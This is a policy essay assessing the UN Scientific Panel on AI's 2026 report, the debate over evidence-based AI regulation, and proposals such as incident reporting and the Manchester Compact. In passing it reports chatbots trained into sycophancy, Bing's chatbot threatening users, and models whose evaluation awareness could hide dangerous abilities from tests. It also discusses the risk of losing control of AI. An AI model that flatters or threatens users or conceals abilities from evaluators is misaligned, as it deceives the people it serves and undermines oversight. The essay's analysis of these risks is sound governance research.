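The Panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. To allow for strong objections, the members agreed at their April meeting in Madrid that each of them would read the finished text and decide whether to sign it. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody refused, and that no member can veto the majority view.

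This rule keeps a lone objector from holding up the whole report, but it also hides ordinary disagreement. Suppose a report has 200 findings and each of 40 members disputes ten of them. That makes 400 objections in all. Hardly anyone would refuse to sign the report over ten findings, so the published text would still show no dissent.

Ressa has called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and at the launch she called it "the minimum we all agree on". The Panel's procedure doesn't support that description. If five members put the chance of some harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, the minimum they all accept is 1%. A group that works towards the middle, as Ressa said the Panel did, would end up near 5%, which is higher than two of the five members' estimates. Bengio's account also differs from hers. He said seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about the things a sufficient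 majority agreed on.

The report is therefore better read as a compromise. It may present the risks as smaller than the most worried members believe and larger than the least worried believe, and its account of AI's benefits may be a similar compromise. Ressa told the Assembly that the members' debate ranged "from risks to opportunities", and that differences between nations were not the hardest part.

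### Where the Panel could not decide

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven "example areas" in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", but it does not use a confidence scale. Its July report uses words such as "may", "likely" and "potentially" throughout without defining them, and includes no dissent from any member.

- "Macroeconomics and productivity": whether faster work on single tasks adds up to growth across an economy.
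- "Labour-market effects": what shape they will take, especially for people early in their careers.
- "Malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors": how large the risk is, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.
- "Environment and resources": how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, which nobody measures in a standard way.
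- "The global AI supply chain": its full effects, from mining to the disposal of old hardware.
- "Effectiveness of governance instruments": whether existing rules and voluntary codes work in practice.
- "Effects at the individual and collective level": how a person's use of AI adds up to changes in a society.

This is probably the most useful page in the report for research funders. But it leaves out how capable AI will become and whether people can keep control of it, the two questions that most sharply divided the Security Council briefers.

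In its section on future trajectories, the Panel describes a single path in which AI agents start to handle real tasks, then form networks, and in the long term improve themselves, with "exponential acceleration of the technology". The Panel calls these trajectories "possible" in the heading, but gives no dates or probabilities and no version in which progress stalls. At the launch, Bengio said the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about future progress, which he then explained better than the report does. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of one, while others expect the exponential trend to continue, and that governments should be ready for either.

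The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as agents become more independent. It didn't mention that some scientists, such as Yann LeCun, think developers will be able to keep very capable systems under control. This omission is hard to reconcile with the Panel's stated job of documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements".

### Two passages compared

The Panel's passage on economic forecasts shows how to report a dispute. It gives the lowest, middle and highest estimates together, then the median of a large survey. A footnote adds that the experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI. A finance ministry can ask its research department to study that question.

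Putting the explanation in a footnote is a weakness, since even Bengio, a co-chair, seems to have missed it. At the launch, he was asked about economists and said that when they reach different conclusions, it is typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". According to the survey in the Panel's footnote, those different pictures account for only a small part of their disagreement.

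The Panel's treatment of elections is much less clear. Its main findings cite "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". A box fifteen pages later is far more cautious, saying that some experts link recent cases to AI interference, that others contest this, and that each case "involves significant nuance". In one case, a platform disputed the finding that it had shown test accounts more material favouring one candidate. The box doesn't estimate how many votes changed in any of these cases. It does cite a laboratory experiment in which a persuasive AI model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points.

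A delegate who reads only the main findings will think that scientists have settled the matter. The Panel could have separated the observation from the disputed inference by writing, "In one year, researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries, 30 of which had held or planned elections. Experts disagree about whether any of them changed a result."

The Panel is also inconsistent about the American study of young workers and the Danish study of workers of all ages. In one place, it calls the difference between them "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes" in different institutions. In another, it says that current research supports no clear conclusion about labour markets. The second statement is better because the studies differ in date and method as well as country. One likely reason for such inconsistencies is that seven groups wrote separate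 parts very quickly, which would also explain why the careful version tends to be in the specialist chapter and the bold one near the front.

### Four complaints about the Panel's method

The Assembly decided who sits on the Panel and what it produces, but the members wrote the rest of the Panel's working rules. One complaint is that no body of governments set these rules, whereas the IPCC's member governments adopt its procedures. Bengio defended the separation at the launch, saying that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example.

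The questions in June support him. The G77, a bloc of developing countries, asked jointly with China whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", while India and Switzerland warned the Panel against prescribing policy. If governments had controlled the text, they would have had to negotiate that disagreement sentence by sentence. This is a reason to keep governments away from the findings, but the Assembly could still agree once on procedures for outside review, dissent and corrections, and then leave the Panel to apply them.

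Another complaint is that thematic briefs get less scrutiny than the annual report. Neither the resolution nor the July report explains how members review a brief. Governments have made a strong case for speed. In June, the EU's delegate pointed out that AI moves faster than annual reports and suggested nine topics for briefs. A brief on one incident also contains fewer claims to check. But it may get more attention than a chapter of a long report, so the full membership should sign it in the same way, with a deadline of days instead of weeks.

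A third objection is to the Panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". The definition mentions no developer, owner or user, which makes it easier to write about harm as if nobody had caused it. For example, the Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, but companies trained those chatbots and decided to release them. This fits Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the Panel treated a company's failings as a technical mystery.

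This criticism is a little unfair to the definition alone, because a definition of AI only has to establish what counts as AI, and the OECD's is much the same. Elsewhere, the Panel wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". But the criticism is fair for particular sentences. "Companies trained chatbots that flatter their users" is just as short as the Panel's version and lets a regulator see who is responsible.

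The strongest complaint is that the co-chairs' public statements go beyond what the Panel wrote. The table compares statements from the launch and the United Nations (2026) press release with the report.

| Subject | In the report | From a co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Improvement is "potentially accelerating" | "It is accelerating" (Ressa) |
| Danger | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | The risks "to our species" are "too high" (Ressa) |
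| Why economists disagree | Mostly how labour markets absorb AI | Typically different expectations of AI itself (Bengio) |
| Agreement | No member has to endorse every point | "The minimum we all agree on" (Ressa) |

Whether a risk is "too high" is a value judgement, which the Panel is not supposed to make. In the co-chairs' defence, spoken answers to reporters can't be worded as carefully as a disclaimer, and both refused several times to recommend policies. Ressa told reporters at one point that she was no longer speaking as a chair. But the sentence about "our species" was a prepared statement that appeared above her Panel title. The Panel could easily require that prepared statements stay within the agreed text or be labelled when they go beyond it.

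### The same chair twice

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were also senior advisers to the report. The Panel cites the report at least seven times, including for the statement that safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". The report appears twice in the Panel's reference list under different numbers, so it looks like two sources.

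The overlap helped in the first year because the new Panel, which had three months to write, could build on a review that more than 100 experts had helped to produce. The two bodies also divided the work sensibly. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the Panel would cover the wider subject.

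The two assessments share a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and one cites the other, so governments have less chance of learning when one is wrong. Their agreement on loss of control, for example, is weak confirmation. A scientist who thinks Bengio overrates the danger also has no second international assessment to turn to.

He has "ultimate responsibility" for the International AI Safety Report but less control over the Panel, where the members elected him, he shares the chair and he can be outvoted. In May he complained that members were resisting the more hypothetical risks. That resistance is a good sign for the Panel's independence, whoever was right about the risks.

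On balance, the arrangement made sense for getting the Panel started but should not last. If the next edition of the International AI Safety Report had a different chair, agreement between the two assessments would mean more, and any disagreement would show governments where to look more closely. Until then, the Panel can reduce the problem by citing the original studies.

### Other ways to build a panel

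The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a council of 40 states that would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, to change the experts' wording, so any 14 states could block a change. As a rough comparison, Russia's draft resolution on AI recently passed by 79 votes to 57, or 58% of those voting for or against. If the council split in the same proportion, about 23 states would support a change, four too few, so a rewrite would need support from well beyond one bloc.

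Letting states record their dissent in footnotes would have an advantage over the Panel's present system, because it would show which governments reject which findings. But readers might mistake a political objection for a scientific one, so the council would need to keep its footnotes separate from the experts' dissents, and objecting states should have to give their evidence.

The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates, and five-to-four decisions don't disrupt markets. The Panel could similarly print a count beside each contested finding, such as "31 of 40 members agree". It would be better to leave out names, since some members may live under governments that would punish them for their answers. Counting everyone equally also has a drawback, because a philosopher's vote on network security is weak evidence. A separate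 count for the relevant working group would show whether the specialists agree with the rest.

### The report goes to Geneva

The Panel's full report lists the areas where the Panel could reach no confident conclusion, but the executive summary leaves that list out. The summary is available in all six official UN languages, while the Panel's page offers the full text only in English and French, so delegates who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish were more likely to rely on the summary. South Korea had asked in June to see the report early enough for delegations to prepare, but the Panel published it on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

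El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia, and its delegate had told the Assembly that the organisers were looking for ways to draw on the Panel's experience in the thematic discussions as well as the formal presentation. The UN expected more than 30 of the Panel's 40 members to attend. That gave governments a chance to ask the authors directly about anything the text had left unclear.

The two-day Dialogue in Geneva could discuss the findings, but it had no procedure for accepting, amending or rejecting them. It included a presentation of the report, speeches by governments and thematic sessions, and its written outcome was a summary by the co-chairs. The meeting therefore did not change the findings' authority, and no government had to declare which findings it accepted.

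Governments can still influence what the Panel studies next. Its members wrote in the July report that they would take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and were ready to take on new tasks from member states. A government that doubts a finding could ask for a thematic brief setting out the strongest evidence on each side.

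## How much evidence is enough to act on?

A government that asks the Scientific Panel for another brief will probably get better evidence, but will have to wait for it. For example, the laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology tested models from mid-2025, and newer models had overtaken them by the time the results came out. A ministry that waited for those results before acting would have learned how dangerous the previous year's models were.

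Both international assessments call this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early must rely on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that evidence "lags behind the pace of AI development". In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say more about the risk of acting early, warning that it can entrench measures that do not work. The Panel cites them when it describes the dilemma, so the two assessments do not offer independent diagnoses.

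The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" after listing ways to measure AI better, such as monitoring models after release. Better measurement shortens the wait, but governments still have to decide what to do until then. Guterres advised, "Do not wait." According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), his reason was that governments and the public will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. That is a plausible reason to adopt rules soon, but it doesn't help anyone judge which rules are good.

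### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and submit to audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Several members of Congress opposed the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

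Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did this for decades by asking for more research. Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and nobody has data on events that have not happened yet. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect the dangers that are hardest to study, however large they are.

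Tobacco and climate change are weaker support for acting on early warnings than they seem. These cases are famous because the warnings were right, and a fair comparison would also count false alarms.

Their better argument distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, for instance by banning the release of a model that fails a test. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them register a model or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the UK had fully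 adopted one, a national institute that studies AI risks.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" calls the downside of making developers register their models "practically negligible". That is probably right for a large company filling in a form, but it might not be for a small developer that had to commission an outside assessment of every model. None of the paper's 15 measures is designed to record what people lose when a useful product arrives late, so a government that relied on them could end up with evidence skewed towards harm.

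One article they criticized was a 2024 piece by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found it vague and pointed out that five of its authors had company ties that it did not disclose. In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others published more specific proposals and listed their company ties. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, with outside testers disclosing whether the developer had paid them or could stop them from publishing bad results. They also asked for public disclosure of safety practices, a system for reporting harm after release, and legal protection for researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since many companies' terms of service forbid doing so. They argued that researchers should measure marginal risk,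 which is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools, such as a search engine.

So the two groups now want much the same first steps. They still differ over how far governments should compel developers to take them and how much proof governments need before limiting what companies may build.

California has moved in the same direction. After the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Newsom recommendations focused mainly on transparency and outside scrutiny. That September he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

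### What early rules can cost

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. His country has the most to lose from such rules, but people elsewhere can lose too. If a licensing system had delayed the Swedish breast-screening software by two years, radiologists would have spent that time reading scans the software could have handled, with no gain in safety.

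Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Some laws apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power while they answer. A company can therefore make a model more dangerous without exceeding the legal threshold. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a badly chosen threshold means some unnecessary paperwork. A threshold used to decide which models a company could sell would be much harder to defend.

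### When a measure is worth its cost

Economists have a simple rule for decisions of this kind. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and a measure that costs C would remove a share r of that loss. C includes any benefits that people give up because of the measure. If the disaster has probability p, the measure saves p × r × L on average, so it pays when

p > C / (r × L)

With L = 1,000, r = 0.2 and C = 5, the threshold is 5/200, or 2.5%. A sceptic who puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% expects the measure to save 1 and should oppose it. A worried person who puts the chance at 10% expects it to save 20 and should support it. Groups of forecasters have differed by about this much. Neither person is reasoning badly, so they could argue about the measure for years without agreeing.

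If a measure had the same effect but cost 0.5, the threshold for acting would be a 0.25% chance of catastrophe. Both camps should then support it, although they still disagree just as much about the danger. In this example, the dispute matters only for measures that cost between 1 and 20, because both camps should accept anything cheaper and reject anything more expensive. A delegate should therefore ask what a measure costs before trying to find out who is right about catastrophe.

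### What is it worth to find out who is right?

Suppose a government thinks that each camp is equally likely to be right, and is considering the measure that costs 5.

| | If the sceptic is right (0.5%) | If the worried person is right (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −4 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Knowing the answer is worth 2, the difference between 7.5 and 5.5, because it would save the government from paying for a measure it did not need. The government should spend up to 2 on a study that would settle the matter, and less on one that might get it wrong. For the measure that costs 0.5, knowing the answer is worth nothing, because the government would take the measure whatever the answer was.

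These figures don't include the loss from waiting. Suppose the measure's costs and benefits accrue evenly over ten years and the study takes one year. Waiting then loses a tenth of the 7.5, leaving 6.75, which is still better than acting now and never reconsidering. If the study took longer than about two years and eight months, acting now would be better.

The government could also act now and repeal the measure after a year if the sceptic turned out to be right. That is worth 7.3 on average, more than waiting. A year of regulation lowers the value of the outcome by 0.4 if the sceptic is right, while a year without it lowers the value by 1.5 if the worried person is right. This is a good argument for early rules with an expiry date, but it depends on governments letting them expire. It also fails if most of the cost comes at the start, because a company that has rebuilt its systems to comply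 can't get the money back.

### Where the sums fail

Nobody knows p, and r, the share of the loss that the measure would remove, is hardly better known. The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. If the measure removed 2% of the loss instead of 20%, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to 25%, and even the worried person should oppose it. People who argue about the dangers of AI often assume that their preferred rule would work.

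Averages are also a poor guide to losses that can happen only once. An insurer can accept a bad year because it expects many ordinary ones, but no later years could make up for human extinction. Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes matters worse, because it would justify any measure with the slightest chance of preventing extinction, whatever its other effects. That would include both a ban on AI and a crash programme to build an AI that might prevent some other catastrophe.

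Whether a decision can be undone also matters. A government that blocks the release of an open model this year can allow it next year, but nobody can recall the model once it is out. This favours caution about the release, but delay can also cause irreversible loss, as when a patient dies waiting for a useful system.

For international bodies, the most serious flaw in these sums is that they add up everyone's costs and benefits as if they fell on one person. Suppose every government accepts the 10% estimate, but the country that hosts the developers pays 4 of the 5 and would suffer only a tenth of the loss. The host would pay 4 to gain 2, so it should refuse, even though the rest of the world would pay 1 and gain 18. More evidence for the 10% estimate would not change the host's mind, but a payment or concession worth more than 2 might. Many of the countries that would benefit also have little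 influence. According to UN trade figures in the Panel's report, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

### Precaution

Governments can try to decide without settling on a probability. The best-known approach is precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a modest version of it, that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective, and judging this requires some view of p and r.

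A stricter standard makes developers show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. Some developers have already done something similar. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The precautionary principle is hard to apply when inaction could also do grave harm. If a government must avoid any serious risk, it can neither release nor withhold a medical AI model that could save lives but could also be misused. Defenders can reply that the principle should apply only to catastrophes, but they then have to say how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts, which is the question the principle was supposed to avoid.

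### Measures triggered by warning signs

Another approach is to agree now on what to do if a specific warning sign appears later. A sceptic who thinks the sign will never appear can sign expecting to give up little, and a worried person gets a commitment that would be much harder to negotiate in a crisis. AI companies already make promises of this kind. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. But the Panel points out that developers choose their own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them.

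A public version would name the test, the tester, the score and the response. For example, if a model broke through the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range in half of its runs, its developer would have to keep it off the market until outsiders had checked its safeguards. Two OpenAI models would already have set off that trigger, which shows that a trigger can apply to real models and that governments would have to agree on one quickly.

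The alarm may also come too late, or not at all. Evaluation awareness could keep a test from detecting a dangerous ability. Even an accurate test has to leave governments time to respond. The length of cyber task that models can manage has been growing almost sixfold a year, so governments that need a year to react have to set the trigger at about a sixth of the task length that worries them. At that level, sceptics will reasonably complain of false alarms. A trigger that applied only to a model's release would not have covered the July break-in, which happened during a company's own testing.

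### Policies that do tolerably under every view

A government can also look for a policy that nobody would regret much, whoever turns out to be right. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best alternative would have done. The table adds a cheaper measure to the example and includes results for a 50% chance of disaster, roughly Irving's estimate.

| Policy | Net benefit at 0.5% | At 10% | At 50% |
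|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Costly measure (costs 5, removes 20% of the loss) | −4 | 15 | 95 |
| Cheaper measure (costs 1, removes 15%) | −0.25 | 14 | 74 |

If the government considers only the 0.5% and 10% views, the cheaper measure is the best compromise because its largest regret is 1, compared with 4 for the costly measure and 15 for doing nothing.

Better general defences often do well on this test. Hospitals that secure their networks benefit even if AI agents never attack them, because criminals already do. Bommasani's group recommended starting with weaknesses that exist even without AI, and Bengio and colleagues list stronger infrastructure as one way to make society more resilient.

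However, the result depends on whose views the government includes. Once it adds the 50% view, the cheaper measure's largest regret jumps to 21 and the costly measure becomes the best compromise, so one extreme opinion changes the policy even if hardly anyone shares it. But if the government leaves out extreme opinions, the policy may be far too weak in the case that matters most. The method shifts the argument from how likely the outcome is to which views are reasonable enough to count, a question that is a little easier for diplomats but no more scientific.

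### The proposals of 2026

Governments can adopt several of this year's proposals without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

| Proposal | Does it need agreement on the danger? | What else governments must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | No | What counts as an incident, and who sees the reports |
| Common testing methods | Not for the methods, but for the pass mark | Which abilities to test |
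| Paris Call | No | Very little |
| Manchester Compact | Not for the principle, but for what follows a failed check | What "control" means |
| Binding framework | Not for reporting duties, but for limits on models | Who pays, and who enforces it |

The case for shared incident reports is the strongest. They require few resources, and they would help settle the disputes that make more demanding measures so hard to agree on. Xinhua reported that Guterres, speaking in Barbados, asked for openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. Near misses are more common than disasters, so countries would learn faster from them. The main difficulty is getting honest reports. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents can turn up in court. Companies with many incidents to report would probably be the least willing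 to share them, unless the scheme protected them from some of the consequences or the law required them to take part.

Common testing methods also have wide support. Sam Altman told G7 leaders that the world needs an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI would gain from such standards if they suited the tests it already runs, so others should write them. People who doubt the risks of AI and people who worry about them can agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but they will disagree about what score should bar a company from releasing it. Negotiators could agree on the methods first and set the pass mark once they have results.

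France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions.

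Under the decision rule, a low cost is not enough to make the declaration worth having. If the Call cost only 0.1 and removed a thousandth of the loss, its threshold would be 10%, four times that of the costly measure. Whether the Call is worth more depends on the common framework that its signatories have promised to build, for which they set no deadline.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain's planned Manchester Compact needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 is an advantage for the plan because both countries are members.

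Burnham justified the plan by saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But people who disagree about pace or danger can still support the principle that humans must keep control. Yann LeCun can support it because he expects control to be easy, and Yoshua Bengio because he fears that it will not be. They would disagree about what to do if one of the Compact's independent checks could not show that people can control a model. If the Compact has no rule for this, each government will decide for itself, probably under pressure from the company concerned. When Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, it complained of a lack of "practical clarity" on global governance. Other governments could fairly apply the same test to the Compact.

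The binding framework needs agreement on the facts more than any other proposal, though parts of it do not. Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation means common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand", according to Xinhua. States could make incident reporting and access for testers compulsory now, since both camps should accept measures that produce information and impose little burden. Limits on what companies may build or release impose a far greater burden, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the limits would prevent it. Negotiators could write those limits to take effect only under specified conditions and to expire on a set date.

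Even so, the countries that host the leading developers would bear most of the burden. The Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. That might persuade those countries to join a framework, but it gives the United States no reason to. It would need something else in return, such as a promise that China would accept the same limits and inspectors.
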